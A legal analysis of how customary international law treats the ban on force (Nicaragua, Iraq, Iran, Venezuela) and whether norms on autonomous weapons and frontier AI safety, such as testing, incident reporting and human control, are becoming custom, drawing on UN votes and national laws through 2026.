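States had used force so often since 1945 that the International Court of Justice, in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), had to explain how a ban on force could be customary law. The Court considered it enough that states generally followed the rule and generally treated contrary conduct as a breach. It held that when a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, the significance of that attitude is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule". A government that sends troops abroad and says it was attacked is accepting that it needs a justification, even if its claim about the attack is false.

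The International Court of Justice accepted that custom might shift if a state relied on a new right or an unprecedented exception and other states shared that view in principle. It found that no state had claimed a legal right to support rebels whose cause seemed worthy. American officials had sometimes justified interventions by citing a country's ideology or level of armaments, but the Court treated these justifications as statements of policy. The United States had relied only on collective self-defence as a legal justification.

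That defence failed by twelve votes to three. The Court held that a state can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border, but not merely by supplying rebels with weapons. It also required the victim to declare that it had been attacked and to ask for help. The Court found that arms had passed through Nicaragua to Salvadoran rebels until early 1981, but it had too little evidence of significant traffic after that. Nobody had told it when any request for help was made. By the time of the judgment, the United States had withdrawn from the case and ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

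The reasoning about excuses fits a rule that states already accept. Breaches do more damage while a rule is still forming, because there is no settled practice for them to depart from. If the United States or China released an untested frontier model in the early years of a testing norm and pleaded an emergency, the excuse would suggest that its government accepted a duty to test, but the release would be evidence against a general practice of testing. A government that wanted to stay outside the duty would do better to deny it than to plead an exception.

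### Reading self-defence more widely

The United States has generally treated the limits of self-defence as law that also binds its allies. In 1981 it joined a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning Israel's attack on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, and said that a state's capacity to injure another did not justify force. In 2003 it defended the invasion of Iraq by citing Iraq's breach of a Security Council ceasefire resolution. Both examples come from *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026) by Brian Finucane, who used to help draft American letters to the Council. However, the United States claims a right to act against an imminent attack, which goes beyond the words of Article 51 of the UN Charter. The International Court of Justice left open whether such a right exists in 1986.

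A wider reading of a rule has practical advantages over an exemption. Allies can adopt it too, and the government that proposes it does not have to admit that it is asking for special treatment. But rivals can also use it. Russia invoked Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### "Unwilling or unable"

The most successful attempt to widen self-defence concerns armed groups operating from another country. Governments used to disagree about whether a group could commit an "armed attack" without a state behind it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence without saying the attacker had to be a state, and few governments objected when the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Afghanistan. The International Court of Justice was more cautious. In 2004 it described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another,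 and in 2005 it declined to decide whether a state could use force against irregular fighters abroad.

Supporters of the wider reading add a condition about the country where the group is based. In Lawfare's *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks explain that a state may act there without consent if the group has attacked it and the host government is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. When Deeks first studied the test, in *Unwilling or Unable*, she found virtually no discussion of what it required. According to Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015), she also found no state that clearly claimed to follow the test out of legal obligation. The test was therefore at most a usage at that stage.

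States made the legal claims during the war against Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized parts of Iraq and Syria. On 23 September 2014, as American bombing in Syria began, the US ambassador wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Iraq had asked for help and that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop attacks from its territory. Canada, Turkey and Australia sent letters with similar wording in 2015. Germany and Belgium argued more cautiously that Syria no longer controlled the area from which the group operated. France relied on self-defence without using the "unwilling or unable" test. By the usual counts, about ten of the UN's 193 members had expressly endorsed the test by 2016.

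Opposition was broader but less specific. Syria complained in 2015 that these governments were distorting Article 51. Russia had warned that bombing Syria without its consent or a Council decision would be aggression, although in 2002 it had threatened Georgia with force on much the same grounds that Washington now used. Brazil and Mexico have criticised the test in UN debates, and China told a UN meeting in 2021 that force against a group abroad requires the host state's consent. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, has repeatedly declared that nobody should reinterpret Article 51. Opinio Juris also cites the 22-member Arab League as evidence against the test, but several Arab governments took part in the bombing of Syria, so the bloc's statements are weak evidence of what those members accept as law.

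Most governments said nothing, so the status of the test depends heavily on whether the letters called for a reaction. Supporters can point out that the letters were public and that any country might one day host an armed group. But the letters concerned Syria and went to UN headquarters, so few foreign ministries would have felt obliged to answer them. Islamic State also had almost no defenders, so a government could welcome the bombing without accepting the legal theory. Similarly, in November 2015 the Security Council called for all necessary measures against the group but endorsed no legal basis for them.

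The better view is that silence counts as acceptance mainly for states whose territory or forces were involved, which leaves too little support for a customary rule. The United States still got most of what it wanted because no one with the power to stop the bombing tried to.

### Whether a state could object to the ban

In theory a government could have tried to object to the customary ban on force instead of reinterpreting it, but every UN member would still be bound by the Charter, as South Africa was over apartheid. If the ban is a peremptory norm, the persistent objector rule does not apply to it either. A few holdouts cannot prevent a norm from becoming peremptory, because conclusion 7 of the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) requires only "a very large and representative majority of States" to accept that status.

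It is less clear that the whole ban qualifies as peremptory. In 1966 the Commission called the Charter's law on the use of force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory norm. The Court quoted this in 1986, but only to confirm that the ban was custom. The Commission's 2022 list names the narrower "prohibition of aggression". Aggression covers the gravest uses of force, so a brief border clash could violate Article 2(4) without being aggression. The list is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the Commission said it had only collected norms it had previously called peremptory, without applying its own method to them. In 2023 the UN General Assembly took note of the Commission's conclusions without endorsing them.

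Self-defence also makes it harder to classify the ban on force as peremptory, because a peremptory norm permits no exceptions and states may lawfully use force to defend themselves. The usual answer is that the norm is defined to exclude self-defence, so self-defence is not an exception to it. But then the boundaries of the norm are as uncertain as those of self-defence. The safest conclusion is that the ban on aggression is peremptory, but it is unsettled whether the ban on lesser force is too.

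Under conclusion 14, a customary rule cannot come into existence if it conflicts with an existing peremptory norm. States can modify such a norm only through a later one of the same rank, which needs the same very large majority. A government that admitted it was creating a new exception to the ban on aggression would therefore need far more support than an ordinary customary rule requires. Presenting the claim as a reading of Article 51 avoids that requirement. If a customary rule on AI were an ordinary one, a frontier AI power could choose between objecting and reinterpreting, a choice governments lack on aggression.

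### The strikes on Iran

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and five days later it told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. A much larger American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC* (McBrien, 2026) summarises the letter of 10 March, in which the United States claimed both self-defence and the defence of Israel and listed hostile Iranian acts going back to 1979. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also described the attack as pre-emptive, an argument rejected in Just Security's *Iran, Israel and the United States at War (2025-2026 Operations)*.

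In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, relied mainly on another argument, that the campaign continued an existing conflict and did not start a new war, according to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026). The Washington Post's *America is fighting a war that Iran chose* (2026), an opinion article, defends the attack on similar grounds. If the conflict was already under way, the ban on starting a war would no longer apply, and each new attack would raise questions only about how the parties fought. A criticism published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law objects that the same argument, when made on Israel's behalf, bypasses Article 2(4) altogether.

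Finucane's reply in Just Security is persuasive. Russia and Ukraine have been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. The United States announced a ceasefire in June 2025 and sent the Council a new letter in 2026, which it would hardly have needed to do if the war had never stopped. Finucane also found no armed attack by Iran on Israel that would have justified either campaign. If past hostilities were enough to justify new attacks, states in a long-running conflict could attack each other whenever they chose.

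Iran has used the same articles. ANI's *Iran Cites UN Self-Defence for Retaliatory Strikes on US* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Iran condemned American strikes on its south under Article 2(4) and cited Article 51 for its own attacks on American bases. Both governments thus accepted the ban, and each accused the other of breaking it. Two American allies, Spain and at first the United Kingdom, restricted military cooperation to avoid complicity in what they considered an illegal war.

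### The capture of Maduro

American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York to face trial. The previous October, the United States had said that its actions around Venezuela, including attacks on boats it accused of smuggling drugs, were consistent with Article 51, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Security Council to meet after US action in Venezuela*. After the raid, its UN ambassador, Mike Waltz, emphasised law enforcement instead, telling the Security Council that "this was a law enforcement operation", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Does Not Want to Occupy Venezuela, US Tells UN Meeting* (2026) reports. International law recognises no general right to make arrests by force in another country, so the United States was either denying that the ban on force applied or trying to create a new exception.

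Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, describes the reactions in its *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). China and Russia accused the United States of violating the Charter. Colombia spoke of "grave violations" of Venezuela's sovereignty, and France said the operation contravened the principle of non-use of force. Most other European and African members called for respect for international law without saying that the United States had broken it. UN News (2026) reports that some delegations thought the action exceptional and justified. In June the US military killed the leader of the gang Tren de Aragua inside Venezuela. In *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*, Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) consider whether the killing was murder.

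### Whether the ban is eroding

D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, describes the legal frameworks on war as already fraying, and Finucane expects states to treat the Iran campaign as a precedent that erodes the ban on the use of force. Under the 1986 test, a customary rule survives frequent breaches if the states responsible claim exceptions and other states treat the conduct as a breach. States that use force have mostly continued to claim exceptions, but other states' responses have become much less consistent.

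| Operation | In the Security Council | In the General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| United States in Grenada, 1983 | The United States vetoed a critical draft | 108 for a critical resolution, 9 against, 27 abstaining |
| United States in Panama, 1989 | The United States, the United Kingdom and France vetoed a critical draft | 75 for, 20 against, 40 abstaining |
| Russia in Ukraine, 2022 | Russia vetoed a critical draft | 141 for, 5 against, 35 abstaining |
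| United States in Venezuela, 2026 | No one had proposed a resolution by February | No initiative by February |

The Ukraine vote shows that most governments will still condemn an invasion. Their restraint over Venezuela seems to have had political causes. Security Council Report notes that some European governments feared losing American support for Ukraine, and that Colombia was trying to repair relations with Washington. States that keep quiet because they depend on the offender are not accepting its conduct as law, just as silence about the bombing of Islamic State did not show acceptance of the theory used to justify it. The Non-Aligned Movement, however, called the Venezuela raid an "act of aggression".

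The ban therefore remains law, and the greater danger is that governments will stop offering legal reasons for breaking it. In its letters on Iran, the United States accepted that force requires an armed attack or an imminent one, however weak its arguments were. At the Council's meetings on Venezuela in late 2025, every member except the United States framed its position in the language of the Charter. According to RTÉ (2026), the Charter did not come up when Waltz spoke to reporters after the raid. A breach without a legal excuse does not confirm the rule, so its effect depends on whether other states are willing to call it a breach.

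## Autonomous weapons: United Nations votes and the search for a binding rule

Governments have voted at the United Nations more often on autonomous weapons than on any other question about AI. These are weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition quoted in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition covers new drones as well as guns that warships have carried for decades, which can shoot down incoming missiles on their own. Few governments want to ban those guns.

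Most proposals for a new rule would require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013 and that the International Committee of the Red Cross now uses. Governments have never agreed on what it means. It could require a person to approve each target, or only require a commander to choose the type of target, the area and how long the weapon may search. The United States has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that a Pentagon directive of 2012, updated in 2023, set as American policy, not as a duty under international law.

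### Four years of resolutions

For about ten years, states discussed autonomous weapons only under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new international law, and the Secretary-General asked for a binding treaty by 2026, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2023). A few weeks later, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that Austria introduced it with a group of 43 states and that 164 states voted for it.

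The full Assembly votes again after the committee, usually in December. The table gives those final votes.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China | Russia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Abstained | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Abstained | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against | For or absent | Against |

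In 2026 the committee approved another text with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The majority held, but that figure does not show whether any of the five countries changed position.

The United States went from supporting to opposing after Donald Trump returned to office. Israel went from abstaining to opposing, and India went from opposing to abstaining. China abstained and Russia voted against every year. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also changed their votes and abstained in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which notes that many of the states that opposed the text or abstained had invested heavily in military AI. These six probably did not want to limit weapons they might need against Russia. Of the six, only Poland was still abstaining by 2025.

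Russia has mostly objected to where states discuss the subject. It told the committee in 2023 that the resolution was an attempt to undermine what states had built under the Convention, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). A state can hold that view and still accept that the law requires human control.

### Resolutions on military AI

The Assembly votes separately on the military use of AI in general, which includes intelligence analysis and planning as well as weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea have led the resolutions on this subject. The United States voted for their text in 2024, when only Russia and North Korea opposed it. In December 2025 the United States voted against a similar text, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. It passed by 167 to five, with five abstentions, and no NATO ally voted with the United States.

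The 2025 resolution urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and its main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared the text would lead to a global regime meant to "institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution created no such regime, and the Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors did not "presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. The United States was objecting to where the talks might lead. Its objection gives other governments early notice of its attitude but does not identify a legal duty that the United States rejects.

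A third resolution, on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, used much firmer language, demanding that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems. United Nations figures show 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The text that came closest to stating a rule therefore had by far the weakest support. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France all voted against it. Yet the American, British and French governments said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. A vote against a resolution is thus weak evidence that a government rejects everything in it, and a vote in favour is also weak evidence that a government accepts a legal duty.

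### What the 2026 Review Conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In September, nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, an additional treaty under the Convention. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

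The conference told the Convention's group of governmental experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, but left open whether that instrument would be binding. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia, while Jurist names both Russia and the United States. During the conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of armed conflict already governs these weapons.

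*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft mentioned a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

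The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The Red Cross committee regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Under the consensus rule, Russia or the United States could still block a binding text in 2028, so Løvold thinks states that want one will have to work outside the Convention.

Governments have gone outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before, negotiating the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines after the Convention's parties failed to agree on a ban. The major military powers stayed out. The treaty still has wide support, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly backed it by 159 votes to one. But several countries then intended to withdraw, mostly neighbours of Russia, which is not a party and cast the only vote against. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia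 could lose members for the same reason.

### The Martens Clause

Without a treaty, the case for a limit on autonomous weapons depends on custom and on the Martens Clause. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. As a compromise, the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed that, in cases the treaty did not cover, people would remain under the protection of principles drawn from established custom, humanity and the public conscience. Later treaties repeat the clause, including the preamble of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties include the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel.

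Supporters of a customary limit argue that a machine cannot show humanity and that letting one choose whom to kill offends the public conscience. They can cite the Assembly's large majorities and appeals such as the August 2026 call by the UN and the Red Cross for urgent rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

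Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. In the 1996 nuclear weapons case, Russia told the International Court of Justice that modern treaties had made the clause redundant. The United Kingdom accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not make a weapon lawful, but said that anyone claiming a ban still had to find it in custom. In his dissent, Judge Shahabuddeen gave the clause far more force, treating humanity and public conscience as legal principles whose content could change with circumstances. The Court called the clause a useful way of dealing with new military technology, but found no specific ban on nuclear weapons.

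This suggests that the clause keeps the general law of armed conflict in force for new weapons but does not by itself ban any of them. There is also no accepted test of public conscience. Large votes are not enough to establish it, since the General Assembly's annual resolutions against nuclear weapons have not settled whether the clause prohibits them.

The general law of armed conflict already limits autonomous weapons considerably. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions before an attack, and call off attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. They can hardly do so with a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. Supporters of human control can therefore argue, as Shahabuddeen did about nuclear weapons, that existing law already covers the matter and that states are now too late to object. Russia makes this argument easier by saying that existing law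 governs these weapons. The argument applies to indiscriminate or unpredictable weapons, but it does not show that a person must approve every target.

### Reported killings in Ukraine

The strongest evidence against a customary requirement of human control comes from the war in Ukraine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes two incidents. In 2024 a swarm of ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people killed this way. The drones' Ukrainian maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said AI had identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people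 taking shelter. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip.

The Ukrainian and Russian armies both have a practical reason to use such weapons, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The two countries are surely among the states specially affected by any rule on autonomous weapons, so a few more such incidents would make it hard to claim a uniform practice of human control.

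The incidents don't settle the question, partly because "meaningful human control" is vague. The operators in Zaporizhzhia picked a type of target and launched the drone, which might satisfy a loose reading of the term but would fail a strict one. Nobody could confirm what the drone had done without examining the wreckage, so much of this practice may stay hidden from other states. Other governments' reactions are therefore more informative than the attacks. A protest would support a specific rule on autonomous weapons if it objected to the lack of human control, but not if it objected only to civilian deaths, which an ordinary missile could also cause.

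Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the law has a gap because it is based on the assumption that a human decides on each attack, and prosecutors would struggle to prove intent when the machine made the final choice. Others answer that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for what it does. Neither view gives much support to a separate customary rule, since one side thinks such a rule has yet to be made and the other thinks it is unnecessary.

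### What the votes prove about opinio juris

The resolutions are weaker evidence of a duty than their vote totals suggest, because they do not state one. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) never uses the phrase "meaningful human control"; the closest it comes is a preamble paragraph stressing "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". Its operative paragraphs call for a comprehensive approach, further exchanges and work on an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government could vote for all of this while believing that international law lets it use autonomous weapons as it likes within the ordinary rules of war.

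The Assembly also voted on individual paragraphs, which gives a better idea of what states accept. According to Reaching Critical Will, the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons passed by 147 votes to none, with nine abstentions. The paragraph on working towards negotiations passed by 138 votes to five, with 14 abstentions. The first vote is good evidence of *opinio juris*, since the paragraph describes existing law and not even the resolution's opponents voted against it. The second paragraph looks towards a future rule, and asking for negotiations tends to imply that the law does not yet contain one.

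That implication is not conclusive, since governments also write treaties to clarify duties they already have. At the Review Conference, one draft said that the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This suited Russia's view that no new law is needed. But if the 2028 text describes human control as already required by law, any government that joins the consensus, including Russia, will have trouble denying the duty later, even if the text itself is not binding.

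The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, which could weaken a later claim to be a persistent objector. It can reply that it endorsed discussions and never a duty. This is a fair defence, and it also weakens any attempt to use the other 160 or so votes as proof of custom. Russia has objected more consistently, but to the forum and to a new treaty. China's abstentions are even weaker evidence of objection. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it has defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. None of the three has built a clear record of rejecting a legal duty of human control, and none has needed to, because the resolutions have not yet asserted one.

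## Frontier AI safety norms: which of them could become customary law

Besides the United Nations votes on autonomous weapons, which concern military use of AI, there are texts that address the companies that build frontier models and the governments that supervise them. These texts are all non-binding, so their value as evidence of custom depends on which governments supported them and what those governments promised.

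### Five texts, from Bletchley to Paris

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Japan, but Russia did not sign. The declaration praised AI's opportunities and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds this combination throughout intergovernmental texts on AI. The signatories also affirmed that developers of frontier models have a special responsibility for safety, including by testing, but no government promised to make its own companies test their models.

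On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It encouraged governments to promote testing before deployment and ways for outsiders to report AI incidents. A government with no intention of regulating AI could join this consensus without giving anything up, so the lack of opposition shows little about *opinio juris*.

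Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, companies signed their own text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It now has twenty signatories, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, and Zhipu AI from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, did not sign. The companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

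Governments then moved away from frontier safety for a while. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from its name. Its declaration called for open, inclusive and ethical AI and had 58 signatories, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025).

The fourth text is the call of September 2026, which 20 countries had signed according to the official list that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. The list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. In press reports, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counted 22. The higher figures may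 come from counting names or from later signatures, since the list stayed open. Eleven of the 20 countries are European, none is in Latin America, and the rest include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing from the call. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China's absence is not a rejection, because China is open to international oversight within a UN framework. In Norway, whose prime minister was one of the two initiators, a professor told the public broadcaster that the call had no real power, Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*.

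Its wording is also softer than the headlines suggested. The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but did not call on governments to require it by law. They asked governments only to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, including by sharing reports of serious incidents. They asked UN member states to "explore" creating an international institution.

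On 9 November 2026 France hosted the signing of a fifth text, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call and the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration. The first list of signatories, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries. By the next day the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of these had also signed the September text, so 24 countries had by then signed at least one of the two. The United States and China had signed neither. Fifteen of the September signatories, including Germany and Singapore, were not on the November list.

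Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak.

### What domestic laws have in common

If governments came to treat AI safety measures as compulsory, the change would probably appear first in their own laws. CSIS compared nine sets of rules up to June 2026. Some are laws, such as California's and New York's. Others are bills, including one that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, or voluntary documents, such as the Seoul commitments, a proposal by Anthropic and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

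The researchers found four measures in all nine: a developer writes a framework for handling severe risks, publishes it (often with sensitive parts removed), assesses its model's dangerous capabilities, and takes steps to reduce the risks.

The rules differ much more on which models they cover. The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, including those of foreign companies that sell there, and regulators can designate smaller models. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. By the estimates CSIS used, only three models had passed California's threshold by May 2026, and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. The state laws also define a catastrophe narrowly, as roughly more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, whereas the EU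 includes violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment. These laws are uniform only in outline, but the International Court of Justice asked for "virtually uniform" practice in the *North Sea* cases.

China regulates AI companies for a different purpose. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The assessment largely covers content, such as political material, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use, which was one of the Paris signatories' concerns. South Korea's AI law is closer to the Western pattern. Since January 2026 it has required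 developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and to prepare for safety incidents.

The similarity between the European and American rules is weak evidence of *opinio juris*, because legislators can copy a sensible idea without believing that they have a legal duty to other states to adopt it. CSIS convincingly attributes the similarity to the same few companies lobbying, and the same researchers advising, in each jurisdiction. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, for example, supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the European code. CSIS calls the process "coevolution" and doubts that it comes from the EU exporting its rules.

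The European Union's AI Act applies in all 27 member countries, but their conduct is weak evidence of custom because, like treaty parties, they are already legally obliged to follow the rules. Even if they are counted, adding China, South Korea and the United States gives only about thirty states with some binding rule on advanced models, and the American rules come from individual US states. The Court called 39 ratifications of the 1958 convention on the continental shelf "hardly sufficient", even though those states had accepted the same rule.

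### Testing four candidate norms

Customary law would bind states, not companies, so each candidate norm has to be a duty on states, such as a duty to require frontier developers to report accidents.

Publishing safety frameworks is the measure that Western rules share most fully, but hardly any national government requires it. In the EU, publication is part of the voluntary code, while the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce risks. The binding duties to publish come from California, New York and Illinois, and the US federal government opposes such laws. According to CSIS, a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a state's practice may be given less weight if it varies, so the federal opposition weakens California's law as evidence of US practice.

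China's 2023 measures do not require companies to publish a framework. The Seoul commitments are the most specific of the international texts, but only companies signed them. Governments have therefore left publication mostly to industry, and it would become a serious candidate for customary law only if several national legislatures made it compulsory.

**Testing before release, with independent evaluation.** Testing itself has the most practice behind it. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, China requires an assessment before public launch, and a US federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release. But the EU is concerned with systemic risks, China mostly with unlawful content, and the United States with threats to national security. A rule broad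 enough to cover all three would require little more than that someone test the model for some kind of problem.

The United States also treats testing as optional. After Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered requiring a review before release, but the order it issued in June made the review voluntary. The US government therefore probably does not believe that international law already requires such a review.

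Evaluation by outsiders has less support. Legislators in both New York and California put it into their bills and took it out before the bills became law, and developers in California need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept it as a requirement. The European code requires it but lets a developer skip it if the model resembles one already considered safe, or if no suitable experts are available. In Paris the companies agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but added that this should be consistent with existing practices, so a developer could keep the promise without changing what it does now.

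Domestic laws treat the reporting of serious incidents more like a real obligation than any other possible norm, with deadlines and an authority that receives the report. The European code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California and Illinois generally allow fifteen days, but only 24 hours when lives are in immediate danger, and New York allows 72 hours. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule would cover an AI system that broke into someone's computers, but not every kind of AI accident.

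All of these reports go to the company's own regulators. A duty between governments would be more useful to other countries, but nobody has accepted one yet. The September signatories called for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". In Paris, governments and companies recognised "the value" of stronger reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments that are still exploring whether to cooperate do not think they are already obliged to. This norm still has the best prospects of the four for becoming customary law, because notification takes little effort, requires no agreement on how to test a model, and produces visible evidence of compliance.

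**Human control.** The September signatories used their strongest wording here: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." A separate sentence says that AI must be developed and used in line with international law. If they thought international law already required human control, they could have said so there. Many more governments would probably agree with the principle, but, as with autonomous weapons, nobody has defined what conduct it requires. A state could comply by keeping a person in the approval chain, requiring an off switch, or banning some kinds of system.

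Lawmakers have backed away from the most concrete form of human control, a duty on developers to be able to shut their models down completely. California's bill containing that duty was vetoed, and none of the newer bills that CSIS examined includes it. Most American bills instead require developers only to assess the risk of losing control. The EU requires human oversight of AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, but that duty depends on how the AI is used, not on how capable it is. In Paris, companies promised to build mechanisms to stop models "within their control, including during training and internal use".

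| Candidate norm | Who requires it by law | The United States and China | Wording of the international texts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | California, New York and Illinois; a voluntary code in the EU | US: some states only. China: not in its 2023 measures | Promises by companies, and requests to them | National laws that require publication |
| Testing before release | The EU and China, for different risks | US: voluntary federal testing. China: compulsory, mostly about content | Encouragement in 2024; a call for "mandatory" testing in 2026 | Agreement on what to test for |
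| Independent evaluation | Illinois; the EU code, with exceptions | US: one state. China: not for the same risks | "Where appropriate" | Firm duties that survive lobbying |
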